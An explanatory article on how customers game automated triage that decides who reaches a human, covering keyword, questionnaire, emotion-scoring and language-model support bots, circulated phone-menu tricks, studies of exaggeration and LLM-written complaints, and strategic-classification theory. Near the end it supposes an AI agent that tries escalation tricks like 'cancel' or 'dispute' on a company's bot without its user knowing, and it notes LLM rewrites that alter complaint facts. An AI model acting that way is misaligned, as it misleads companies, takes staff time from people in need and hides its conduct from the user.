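# How People Game the Automated Triage That Decides Who Reaches a Human

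## How automated triage decides who reaches a person

Automated triage is the use of software to decide which incoming requests a person will handle, and how soon. Companies use it for customer complaints, health services for reported symptoms, crisis lines for text messages, and online platforms for posts that may break their rules. A triage system escalates a request by passing it to a member of staff or moving it up their queue. Ideally, escalation would depend on true need, meaning how much a request would gain from human attention, but software cannot measure that directly. It relies on what people type, say, press or tick, which they can partly control. People can learn which words, tones and categories get a human response, and some exaggerate to get one.

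Organisations ration human attention because it is expensive and they receive many requests. According to *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024), by the business research firm Gartner, the median contact costs $1.84 when customers serve themselves and $13.50 when an employee helps by phone, chat or email. Budgets leave little room for more employees. Gartner (2026) found that customer service leaders' spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had grown by 2%. Yet in a mid-2010s survey of 1,321 Americans, which its researchers described in The Conversation's *Customer service on hold*, 90% wanted a live agent at the outset and 83% had reached one by the end. When so many customers want a person, organisations can learn little from that preference about who needs one most.

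Public services and platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool to scan about 2 million messages a month from people claiming Universal Credit, a state benefit, according to the tool's public record, *Urgent Journal Messages*. Staff used to flag the urgent messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. DWP software also scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that the writer is vulnerable, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. In December 2021, around 15,000 reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, were checking over 2 million items a day, or more than 130 each.

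### The main kinds of system

All triage systems turn something observable into a score or a category, then apply a rule to it. They differ in what they observe and in what the rule can do. It may connect someone to a person at once, place them in a queue, put a red flag on a caseworker's screen or send an automated answer.

Keyword and menu rules are the oldest approach. A phone menu takes a button press or a spoken word and connects the call to whatever the company has assigned to it. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service, used a keyword rule when it launched in 2013. Its paper *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) explains that staff chose 50 words, mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If a texter's opening messages contained any of them, software marked the conversation as an imminent risk and moved it to the top of the queue. The rule escalated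 "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge". The service replaced it with a statistical model trained on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

The DWP tool is a keyword rule with weights. It searches each message for known words and phrases and feeds the matches into a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability. In its usual form the formula is

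p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where x₁ is 1 if the first phrase appears and 0 if not, w₁ is the weight of that phrase, and b sets the starting level. If p passes a chosen threshold, the message gets an urgent flag. The weights simply add up, so a phrase with a large positive weight raises the score of any message that contains it, whatever the rest of the message is about.

Questionnaires replace free text with fixed questions, and a red-flag answer to some of them decides the outcome immediately. NHS 111, England's urgent-care service, uses questionnaires by phone and online. Its call handlers, who are not clinicians, follow a set of branching questions called NHS Pathways. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, they first check consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, along with a few serious conditions that callers name themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. A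 sufficiently serious answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise, each answer determines the next question until the caller is assigned a level of care and a time frame for it. Callers who are asked more questions therefore generally have milder problems. The NHS tells users of the online version, "You cannot request a callback"; they are offered a call from a nurse only if their answers call for one.

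Emotion scores measure how a person sounds. The best-known design for telephones is *Call routing based on the caller's mood*, a patent by Peter Bohacek and Dieter Schulz, filed for the telephone company Mitel. The system measures how fast, how long and how often a caller presses the keys, as well as the loudness and speed of the voice. It also detects swear words and phrases such as "come on already". Neural networks combine these into a level of annoyance. If that level passes a preset threshold, the switch routes the call to agents who are good with annoyed customers, and the agent's screen shows the caller's estimated mood. Callers who sound angry therefore get a better-trained person but not necessarily a faster answer, although the inventors also suggest connecting callers who keep pressing 0 to an operator. They add that callers should generally not know they are getting special treatment.

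Press accounts of this patent are unreliable. HuffPost UK's *This Trick Lets Americans Bypass Those Awful Automated Phone Systems* dates it to 1977, but it was first filed in Britain on 11 November 1997, followed by a US application on 10 November 1998 and a US grant on 25 June 2002. The article also describes it as a swearing detector, but the main claims, which set the legal scope of the invention, cover only how callers press the keys. A narrower claim that builds on those adds word detection. A patent shows that somebody designed a system, but not that a given pharmacy or airline uses one.

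Emotion scoring is an ordinary feature of software for written support. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has a model that rates the first message of each ticket on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative, with a separate estimate of confidence. Zendesk has tuned the model so that merely having a problem does not count as negative. This is sensible, since nearly everyone who writes to support has a problem, but the label therefore reflects the customer's feelings about the problem more than the problem itself. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* shows companies how to send very negative tickets to a senior agent or shorten the deadline for the first reply. The marketing company Klaviyo also treats urgency as a type of sentiment. Its *Use Customer sentiment analysis to route and prioritize support in Helpdesk* describes a language model that scores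 each conversation from 0 to 10 and attaches one label, such as "Positive", "Negative" or "Urgent".

Ranked queues have no fixed pass mark. They put every item in order, and staff work down from the top. Meta names three factors that decide what its reviewers see first: how severe the potential harm is, how quickly the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Researchers at the company gave the formula, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, call integrity value:

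integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Harmless content has a severity of zero, so the predicted severity of an uncertain post already accounts for the chance that it is harmless. That severity is multiplied by the post's expected views plus a constant, which keeps severe posts with small audiences from scoring too low. In an example with invented numbers, the constant is 1,000. A mild violation (severity 1) with 50,000 expected views scores 51,000, and a severe one (severity 50) with 200 expected views scores 60,000. Without the constant, the severe post would score only 10,000, below the mild one. Meta then ranks posts by how fast this value is changing, because a post that is gaining viewers now does more harm with each hour of delay. In a 2021 test, the method raised the total value of the reviewed content by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) with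 the same number of reviewers. The older ranking would have needed about 780,000 more hours of human review a year to match it.

Fewer posts now reach that queue. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta plans to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make certain decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

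The newest systems use a language model that talks to the customer and has instructions about when to hand over to a person. Twilio's developer guide *Escalate to human agent* includes a sample instruction to hand over if the customer explicitly asks for a human, two attempts have failed, the issue is a billing dispute or account security, or the customer expresses frustration. Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, has similar defaults. As of late 2026, it hands over at once when a customer clearly asks for a person. If a customer is upset, repeats themselves across three turns, or types only "agent" or "support", Fin offers a handover instead, and only once per conversation. Companies can add rules based on data, such as a large order, and guidance in plain language. One suggested piece of guidance, much like the keyword list of 2013, tells Fin to escalate immediately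 if the customer uses words like "ridiculous" or "waste of time".

Much of automated triage is a classification problem. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, describes the part of Fin that decides whether to escalate. It uses the conversation so far and the company's guidelines to choose between escalating, offering to escalate, and letting Fin answer. A small model trained on 4 million examples handles 90% of cases with over 98% accuracy, and a large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complicated. The small model also records a reason, such as "angry", "request" or "guideline". These reasons describe the conversation or the company's policy, so the accuracy figure measures how well Fin followed the policy, not whether the policy picked out the customers with the greatest need.

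Companies can also instruct a support bot not to hand customers over to a person. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced in February that Fin had become better at following such instructions, but the company's help pages warn that they may fail when a customer clearly asks for a human.

### False refusals and false escalations

A triage system can deny human attention to someone who needs it (a false refusal), as when the keyword rule missed the texter near the bridge, or give it to someone who doesn't (a false escalation). Fin's makers see many false escalations. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* observes that most customers accept a handover when offered one, even when the software could have solved the problem. When the number of staff is fixed, the two errors are linked, because every false escalation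 uses time that could have gone to someone in need.

Engineers usually report the errors as precision and recall. Precision is the share of escalated requests that deserved it, and recall is the share of deserving requests that the system escalated. The DWP tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024. About 847 of every 1,000 messages it flagged were not urgent, and it missed about 203 of every 1,000 urgent messages. The department considers the low precision normal for such a rare event, and a caseworker needs only a glance to dismiss a wrong flag. An urgent message that the tool misses waits longer, but staff still reply to every message in the end. The same rates would be much harder to defend in a system where an unflagged request never reached a person.

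False refusals are also harder to count. Avadhanula and colleagues note that Meta learns the true severity of a post only when a human reviews it, so the system has to send some uncertain posts to reviewers to find out what it is missing. The DWP's training data has a similar gap because support staff had flagged only messages that contained particular keywords, so urgent messages without those words may appear in the data as non-urgent. If the 2024 figures are based on the same kind of labels, the real recall is lower than 79.7%.

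### Lying, exaggerating and translating

People who want to get past a triage system can change what they express in several ways, and one of them is perfectly honest.

Lying means asserting something false, as when a patient with a sore throat says that they are struggling to breathe. Exaggerating means expressing more urgency or distress than you would if nothing depended on it, in order to win escalation. For example, a customer who is mildly annoyed about a late parcel writes that they are furious. The parcel really is late, but the score for anger comes out too high. Exaggeration misleads the system even when the customer has a real emergency and the decision turns out to be right.

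Translating means stating a real need, at its real strength, in words the system recognises. If the texter near the bridge had also written "suicidal", the old rule would have put them at the top of the queue, and the message would still have been true. Some people have to translate more than others. The DWP lists non-standard spelling as a known source of wrong predictions, so a claimant who uses it may have to rephrase a message that would have worked for somebody else.

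A message that contains "suicidal" may come from a liar, an exaggerator or a person who has finally found the right word, and the three can look identical from the outside. It would still be a mistake to treat loaded words as suspect. NHS Pathways has a fast route for callers who declare a heart attack or a stroke because, on its evidence, those callers are often correct.

### A help desk with 75 slots

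In a hypothetical example, a help desk receives 1,000 requests a day, of which 100 are urgent and need a person, and 900 are routine and do not. The staff can handle 75 requests a day, so at least 25 urgent requests will not reach a person each day, however good the triage system is.

The triage system's only input is expressed urgency, a score from 0 to 10. When nobody exaggerates, this score equals natural expression, which is spread evenly from 0 to 6 among routine users and from 5 to 9 among urgent ones. The system escalates everyone who scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 6, it escalates no routine users and three quarters of the urgent ones, since 6 to 9 covers three of the four points in their range. These 75 people exactly fill the 75 slots. Staff who picked 75 requests at random would reach seven or eight urgent users on an average day.

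Other thresholds do worse. For a threshold t between 5 and 6, the system escalates 25 × (9 − t) urgent users and 150 × (6 − t) routine ones. The results below assume that when more than 75 people qualify, staff choose among them at random.

| Threshold | Urgent users above it | Routine users above it | Urgent users who get a slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 30 |
| 5.8 | 80 | 30 | about 55 |
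| 6 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 7 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

At a threshold of 6, the system wrongly refuses the 25 urgent users who sound calmest, though nothing in the example suggests they need help any less. They score between 5 and 6, within one point of reaching a human. The same band contains 150 routine users, so a person in it has a one in seven chance of being urgent.

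## How customers learn what gets them a person

In the help-desk example, a customer who scores just under 6 needs a slightly higher score to reach a person, but has to know what raises it. Companies rarely tell their customers. Bohacek and Schulz, who designed the mood-based call routing, thought callers should generally not know about it. Twilio and Intercom publish their usual triggers, but in guides for the businesses that buy their software. Customers mostly find out by accident, by trial and error, or from other people's tips.

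### How a trick spreads

One famous trick, swearing at the automated phone menu, began as an accident and became general advice through two articles. In 2012 a Reddit user phoned Apple to order a keyboard for an old laptop, tried every option in the menu, lost patience and swore. By his account, which VICE quoted, the system stopped in mid-sentence and apologised, and about ten seconds later he was talking to a technician. On 21 November The Next Web reported in *Want to get through to a human quicker on Apple's support line?* (2012) that Apple's system "is programmed to listen for signs of distress". VICE cited that report as confirmation and told its readers to "Let the expletives fly".

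A single call cannot show why the trick worked. The system may have recognised the swear word, or it may have transferred him because it couldn't match what he said to any menu option. The Next Web quoted another Reddit user, who said he had worked in quality assurance for AppleCare, Apple's support service. He said swearing, like pressing zero, would only reach a "call director", who would apologise and transfer the caller back to the correct queue.

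Customers learn other tricks from social media. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a TikTok video in which Liz Kamlet told viewers to enter "0#" three times whenever a phone menu asked why they were calling. The Daily Mail tried it on eight large American companies and got through at five, including Chase Bank and American Airlines. AARP warned that the trick might not last now that the video had gone viral. A company that notices too many callers using a shortcut can remove it, so it may no longer work for people who hear of it late.

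Advice columns spread the tricks. Kim Komando, an American radio host who writes about technology, published a list on Fox News, *Secret phrases to get you past AI bot customer service* (2025), and the same tips appear in Austin Genealogical Society's *Defeat the bot*. They include waiting ten seconds before each answer, talking nonsense until the system has failed to understand three times, and choosing a language that doesn't match your accent. Komando also tells readers that many companies design their systems to exhaust callers until they hang up, and someone who believes that will probably feel less guilty about fooling the system.

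Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, spent a week in mid-2026 testing ways to get past the customer service bots of Amazon, Walmart, AT&T and other companies. She reports in *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots* that plain requests were the most reliable. Saying or typing "agent", "representative", "human" or "escalate" worked on 6 of the 10 bots she tried, and every time at Amazon. If a bot had already failed twice, repeating that she needed a human nearly always got her transferred. She also reached a person sooner through a company's website chat than through its app.

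One caller's fastest method was to say that she wanted to cancel her account, "even when I had no intention of canceling", and then explain the real problem to whoever answered. Pretending to be confused worked poorly. Silence, gibberish and random key presses worked only twice, and her cable company's bot ended the call when she tried them.

The tricks that worked for Caswell closely match the rules that companies write for their bots, such as Twilio's sample instruction. Her account is unusually careful but still anecdotal. She names five companies but counts ten bots, and doesn't report how many times she tried each trick or how long each took. She also didn't check how often a plain description of the problem would have reached a person anyway. Her test shows that the tricks can work on current systems but gives only a rough idea of how often.

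Callers are often advised to threaten to cancel when they don't mean it, which is a lie, unlike asking for an agent. ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot?* describes its writer saying "cancel service", "close account" or "dispute charge" instead of "technical support", even when technical support is the reason for the call. That writer and one other argue that the first person to answer can always transfer the call. The transfer is little trouble for the caller, but the call takes up the time of staff whose job is to help people who really are leaving or disputing a charge.

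Customers can also bypass triage by complaining in public. Caswell does this only when nothing else works, and suggests politely posting what the problem is and how long the customer has been stuck. Christina McAllister, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, writes in *An Insider's Guide to Navigating Customer Service* that a public audience is one of the few things that push companies to respond properly. People with many followers presumably benefit most, however much they need help.

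### Whether anger pays

Swearing may get a caller past the software, but a person then decides what the caller gets. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019) found that whether stronger anger earns a customer more money depends on who reads the complaint.

In their main experiment, 157 business students in Israel and Singapore played a bank employee answering a written complaint about a commission of 1.3% a quarter. The complaint had two versions with the same facts. Both were angry, but the angrier one added exclamation marks and "How dare you!", and demanded compensation "immediately". Students in Israel offered the angrier customer about twice as much as the milder one, while students in Singapore offered the angrier customer about a third as much.

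The researchers attributed the difference to power distance, the extent to which people accept inequalities of power and status as legitimate. It tends to be low in Israel and high in Singapore. Because the two countries differ in many other ways, the researchers next tested 131 MBA students at one American university. They measured the students' power distance more than a week before giving them the same task, and found the same pattern.

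| Who set the compensation | Milder complaint | Angrier complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |
| American MBA students, low power distance | $67 | $129 |
| American MBA students, high power distance | $166 | $87 |
| Service workers, told that customers could not harm them | $27.72 | $20.62 |

The American students also rated how threatening and how polite the customer seemed. Those low in power distance found the angrier customer more threatening, and this helped explain why they paid more. Those high in power distance paid less because they thought the anger was inappropriate.

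The last experiment tested whether anger stops helping customers when staff have no reason to fear them. In it, 65 experienced service workers, most of them low in power distance, answered a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee. They read a notice saying that customers at this firm could not harm staff and that staff did not feel threatened. They gave the angrier customer less than the milder one. This fits the theory that anger works through fear, but every participant saw the notice, so there was no comparison group. The complaint had also changed since the earlier experiments. The sum was much smaller, and the milder customer was now only "a little angry", so the notice may explain only part of the reversal.

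None of the participants was spending a real company's money, and their offers varied widely. In Israel, offers to the angrier customer had a mean of $259 and a standard deviation of $314. The experiments also had no calm customer to compare with the angry ones. Glikson and colleagues cite a 2018 negotiation study by Adam and Brett that included one and found that low and moderate anger won more concessions than no anger or intense anger.

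Customers who exaggerate their anger can overdo it. If software escalates everyone above a certain level of anger, there is no penalty for going far past that level, but a human reader may find the same message offensive. Caswell advises being blunt with the bot and kind to the human agent, which works only if the agent doesn't know how the customer treated the bot. In Bohacek and Schulz's design, the agent's screen shows the caller's estimated mood, so a caller who faked rage for the software would have to explain it to the agent.

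### Whether people behave differently towards machines

People seem readier to cheat a machine than a person. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found this in four studies. Participants expected to feel less guilty about wronging an AI system or a robot, and the effect shrank when the researchers gave the machine humanlike features. *The Impact of AI Service Workers on Opportunistic Complaint Behavior* (Baker, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, found the same for exaggerated complaints. People saw exaggeration as more wrong when the agent was more humanlike, which made them less likely to exaggerate.

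Fear of being caught apparently has little to do with why people exaggerate more to machines. It did not significantly explain how likely Baker's participants were to exaggerate, and Kim and colleagues also ruled out the idea that people simply think machines are worse at spotting cheats. Exaggerating to a machine seems to bother people less. Gaming ability, or how easily a person can exaggerate, depends on conscience as well as language, knowledge and temperament, so replacing a call-centre worker with a bot may make exaggeration easier even for customers who have never read a list of tricks.

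Customers may also write more harshly to a machine without exaggerating, because they drop their usual politeness. *Tell me the truth* (2027) found that people gave more honest feedback to service robots than to human employees because they worried less about hurting anyone's feelings. The effect was smaller when the robot seemed emotionally capable. Researchers therefore cannot tell who is exaggerating by comparing the tone of messages to bots and to people, unless they also know how the writers feel.

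*Chatbots in Disguise*, by Kan, Yu, Jia and Tan, measured both the negative emotion people reported and the negative emotion they expressed. In two laboratory experiments, participants complained to an agent on a food delivery platform over two rounds. Some knew that the agent was a chatbot, some that it ran on ChatGPT and some that it was a human, while a fourth group did not know what it was. Only the fourth group showed significant strategic behaviour. Its members reported less negative emotion but expressed more, which is close to exaggeration in the strict sense. They were also the least satisfied.

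Participants in the experiment showed no significant strategic behaviour, whether they knew they were dealing with a chatbot or a human. This result is hard to reconcile with those of Kim and Baker, because if people feel freer to cheat a machine, the chatbot group should have exaggerated more.

The studies may have measured different acts. Kim and Baker studied conduct that participants could recognise as wrong, such as inflating a complaint to gain from it. Guilt normally restrains such conduct, and replacing the human with a machine weakens that restraint. Sounding angrier than you are is less clearly wrong, and many people would hardly call it dishonest. If guilt never held them back from it, replacing the human with a machine would not remove any restraint.

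Customers also need a reason to think that putting on an act will work. Someone who knows the agent is a chatbot may assume it won't respond to anger, while someone who knows it is human may expect a response but feel embarrassed about acting. A customer who doesn't know could hope the act will work and feel little embarrassment. That would explain why only the fourth group put on an act, though this is a guess. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that a chatbot responds to emotion and others that it doesn't.

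The two rounds may also matter, since participants could learn from the first how the agent responded and adjust in the second, which they couldn't do in a single encounter. A nonsignificant result in the disclosed groups doesn't prove that nobody in them exaggerated, since a modest effect can go undetected in a laboratory experiment.

Kim and Baker's results suggest that people will lie more to bots, while *Chatbots in Disguise* suggests that they will fake more emotion when they can't tell whether they're talking to one. If both are true, a company that hides its chatbot's identity may get both behaviors, because customers who guess that it's a machine feel less guilt about lying and those who are unsure fake emotion.

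### Letting software write the complaint and wait on hold

Until recently, customers had to know how to sound convincing, but a language model can now do the writing for them. The evidence on this is much better than the evidence on phone tricks. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent between 2015 and 2024 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency that forwards complaints to banks and lenders for a response. Language model use rose sharply after ChatGPT was released. The researchers estimate that using one raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

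Shin and colleagues used an instrumental variable because people who use a language model may differ in other ways from people who don't, which could bias a simple comparison of the two groups of complainants. An instrumental variable must affect whether people use a language model but have no other influence on the outcome. The estimate depends on that assumption and on correctly identifying which complaints a model wrote. Shin and colleagues identified them with AI-detection software, which makes mistakes.

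*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes an experiment in the 2023 version of the work that supports the finding. When ChatGPT rewrote real complaints, participants' ratings of the chance of compensation rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. In the bureau's data at that time, 56% of complaints that were probably AI-written won relief, against 37% of the others, but this comparison doesn't control for other differences between the two groups. The AI-written complaints were also more coherent, more polite and easier to read. The customers who did better were therefore those who sounded calm and competent, the opposite of what VICE told its readers in 2012.

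Much of this is probably customers putting honest complaints into clearer words. Shin and colleagues also found negative selection, meaning that the people who used a language model would otherwise have been likely to do worse. For them, the technology may correct an unfairness. But the study measured whether people got relief, not whether they deserved it, so it cannot distinguish customers who explained themselves better from those who overstated their case.

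The same help makes it easier to exaggerate. If a refund is worth $100, a 6.9-percentage-point better chance of getting it is worth $6.90 on average. A customer may not spend an hour writing a persuasive letter for that, but will probably spend two minutes. Asking a model to make a complaint sound more serious takes no more effort than asking it to make the complaint clearer. The customer no longer needs to write well, know which terms matter or have the temperament to sound furious, which leaves conscience as the main deterrent.

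A language model can exaggerate a complaint without being asked to, so a customer who wanted only better grammar could end up overstating their claim. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite complaints to the bureau in different styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models then checked a sample of the rewrites. One found changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, mostly in amounts, certainty, responsibility, or who and what was involved. The two models rarely agreed on which rewrites had these changes, so the true rate is uncertain.

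Language models increasingly read complaints as well as write them, which could change what is worth exaggerating. Priest had three AI systems choose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. Writing style made little difference on average. Styles typical of older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but payment rates differed by no more than half a percentage point on the 1,000 complaints Priest had held back for the final test. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about payment between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

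Facts mattered far more than style. Priest made some complaints stronger by adding a documented bank error with a financial loss, and made others weaker by blaming the customer. The difference between these versions was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between styles. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten made the two GPT models in the study award money 6 to 12 percentage points more often. The systems had only the text, so an invented loss would have counted as much as a real one. They were choosing remedies, not deciding who reached a person, but a triage system that judges a request from its text alone has the same weakness. A false fact would help a customer much more than an angry tone. A company that can look up the account would catch some of these lies, but not, for example, a false claim about what an employee promised on the phone.

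Other software takes over the waiting. GetHuman, a free service that Caswell recommends, can work through a phone menu, wait on hold and call the customer back once an employee is on the line. Komando (2026), in *Companies are finally bringing humans back*, says that phones can now wait on hold for their owners. Long waits used to discourage people with minor problems, but also people with serious problems who couldn't spare an hour. As more people use software to wait for them, long waits will discourage fewer people in both groups, and companies will have to rely more on what customers say about their problems.

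The accounts of these tools describe what they do, but don't measure how many people use them or whether those people exaggerate more. Waiting on hold is also simpler than carrying on the conversation. An AI agent that talked to the company's bot for the customer could repeat Caswell's week of trials in an afternoon, trying "cancel", "dispute" and "legal" in turn, and then share the results with its other users. A trick would no longer need a viral video to spread, and the customer might never know that the agent had used it.

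## Gaming a threshold: the theory of strategic classification

A company that knows its customers exaggerate can set its rules to allow for this. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their inputs and get a better result. Podimata (2025) surveys the field and also calls it incentive-aware machine learning. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015).

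Hardt and colleagues open with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. But parents who found out could fill the attic with unread books, and the number would soon predict very little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Institutions often respond by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is unreliable, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. So they assume that everyone knows the rule, and ask how accurate it can still be.

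### The game

The game has two players, an institution and a person whom it judges. They play in this order:

1. The institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects every possible set of features.
2. The person, who knows the rule, may change their features from x to y, at a cost of c(x, y).
3. The institution applies the rule to y.
4. The person scores 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost. The institution scores a point if its decision was right for x, the original features.

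Economists call this a Stackelberg game, which means that one side commits itself first and the other responds. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to the person. Someone whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change anything. Anyone else looks for the cheapest features, y, that the rule would accept, and switches to them if

c(x, y) < 2.

This is the best-response condition. At a cost of exactly 2 the person gains nothing by switching, and the model assumes that they don't.

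The institution's score depends on the original features because gaming changes only appearances. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that the right decision about a person stays the same however they change their features. In triage, x is the person's natural expression and y is the urgency they express. If a customer rewrites an email about a late parcel in capitals, it is still about a late parcel.

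### Raising the threshold at the help desk

The help desk from the earlier example has 75 slots for 1,000 requests a day. Natural expression runs from 0 to 6 among the 900 routine users and from 5 to 9 among the 100 urgent ones. When nobody exaggerates, a threshold of 6 fills all 75 slots with urgent users.

Now suppose that reaching a person is worth 2 units of effort to users, that each added point of expressed urgency takes 1 unit, and that users expect to be served if they pass. Anyone less than 2 points below the threshold will exaggerate just enough to reach it. At a threshold of 6, everyone with a natural expression above 4 will pass, including all 100 urgent users and 300 routine ones. If staff fill the 75 slots at random from these 400 people, about 19 urgent users get one.

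The desk can respond by raising the threshold.

| Threshold | Natural expression needed to pass | Routine users who pass | Urgent users who pass | Urgent users who get a slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | above 4 | 300 | 100 | about 19 |
| 7 | above 5 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| 8 | above 6 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 9 | above 7 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A threshold of 8 selects the same 75 people as a threshold of 6 did when everyone was honest. The most upset routine user would have to exaggerate by 2 points, which is no longer worth the effort. But 50 of the 75 urgent users now have to exaggerate, by one point on average. Their combined effort is 50, and the 75 slots are worth 150 in total, so a third of the benefit is lost. An urgent user who can't or won't exaggerate now needs a natural expression of at least 8 to be selected.

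### Why the same correction works more generally

Adding 2 to the threshold is a simple case of the rule that Hardt and colleagues recommend. They prove that the rule is nearly optimal when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost, and switching from one set to another costs the difference between the two. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to show 100 has to buy 50 more.

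With separable costs, anyone who can reach some set of features that the rule accepts can also reach the accepted set with the lowest cost. That set therefore determines who gets in, however complicated the rule is, and the institution loses nothing by replacing the rule with a single cost threshold, s. The people who get in are those whose original features were worth more than s − 2. To choose s, the institution takes a sample of people whose correct classification it knows. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors it would make after everyone who could meet the threshold had changed their features to do so. It then publishes the threshold with the fewest errors.

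Given enough examples, this method comes as close as the institution likes to the best accuracy that any rule can achieve against people who game it. That accuracy may still be poor, because the rule has to sort people by features that are hard to fake, and in a support message those features may have little to do with need. Anyone can add exclamation marks. A record of three failed payments is hard to invent, but it doesn't show how much the customer needs a person.

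There is no such shortcut for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, which means nobody knows how to do it quickly.

### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review and recommend places. Of the 60 available features, they used the 15 that best separated spam from genuine reviews.

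They then gave each feature a rough cost. Spam usually needs a link or a phone number to be useful, so they set the cost of removing one at 1 per unit. Gaining followers also cost 1, while adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming.

To make the test harder for their method, the researchers gave it the wrong costs, adding random errors to the weights and leaving out part of the true cost. Their method still classified the reviews more accurately than the standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little. Hybrids of the two methods often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

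The researchers simulated the spammers in this experiment by calculating what a perfectly rational spammer would do and changing the data to match. The results are good evidence that the method can tolerate errors in the assumed costs, but they can't show whether real people respond as the model predicts. The researchers also called their costs "rather arbitrary". They set the cost of raising a review's sentiment score at ten times the cost of adding capital letters. For a customer with a language model, sounding angrier and typing in capitals both take almost no effort.

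### When places are fixed

In the basic model, the institution can accept as many people as it likes, so gaming harms only the institution. But a help desk has a fixed number of slots, so each person who gets one by exaggerating takes it from someone else.

The first few exaggerators do the most damage. If the threshold is 6 and everyone is honest, 75 urgent users fill the 75 slots. When one routine user exaggerates and passes, 76 people compete for those slots, and urgent users lose 0.99 of a slot on average. Once all 100 urgent users and 299 routine ones pass, one more routine user takes only about 0.05 of a slot from the urgent group, because routine users already have most of the slots. Someone who thinks "everybody does it" is therefore partly right that their own exaggeration makes little difference.

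Crowding also makes exaggeration less attractive, at least to people who notice it. When 400 people pass, each has a 19% chance of a slot, which makes passing worth about 0.38 rather than 2. If users took this into account, they would exaggerate by at most some smaller amount, g. For g up to 1, the number who pass is 75 + 175g. Setting g equal to the value of passing gives

g = 2 × 75 / (75 + 175g),

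and g comes to about 0.74. About 204 people then pass, 93 of them urgent, and about 34 urgent users get a slot. This is better than 19, though still less than half of what the desk achieved with honest users.

Many triage systems, including Meta's, rank requests instead of using a threshold. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic Ranking*, study this kind of competition, using college admissions as their example. Each applicant starts with a level of skill and chooses how much effort to add. The college then ranks applicants by score and fills a fixed number of places. Liu and colleagues prove that if effort is equally hard for all applicants, it doesn't change anyone's chance of admission, even though everyone in contention works harder. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so a score worth reaching for a less skilled applicant is also worth reaching for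 a more skilled one.

The same reasoning applies to a help desk that drops its threshold and serves the 75 people who express the most urgency. A routine user with a natural expression just below 6 would exaggerate by almost 2 points to get a slot, so the winners have to reach about 8 to keep routine users out. Competition among users produces the same threshold that a well-informed desk would have chosen. The same 75 urgent users get the slots, and 50 of them have to exaggerate.

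In admissions, some of that effort is useful. Liu and colleagues assume that the college and society both benefit when applicants raise their scores, for example by learning more. A help desk gains nothing when its customers sound more upset, so in triage the effort is wasted. The reassuring result about who gets in also depends on everyone finding it equally hard to raise their scores. Liu and colleagues find that when one group has better resources than another, competition can widen the gap between them.

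### What people do when they know the rule, or think they do

The model assumes that people know the rule, but most customers don't. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that people share only a set of beliefs about which rule the institution might be using, and that they do whatever gives them the best result on average given those beliefs.

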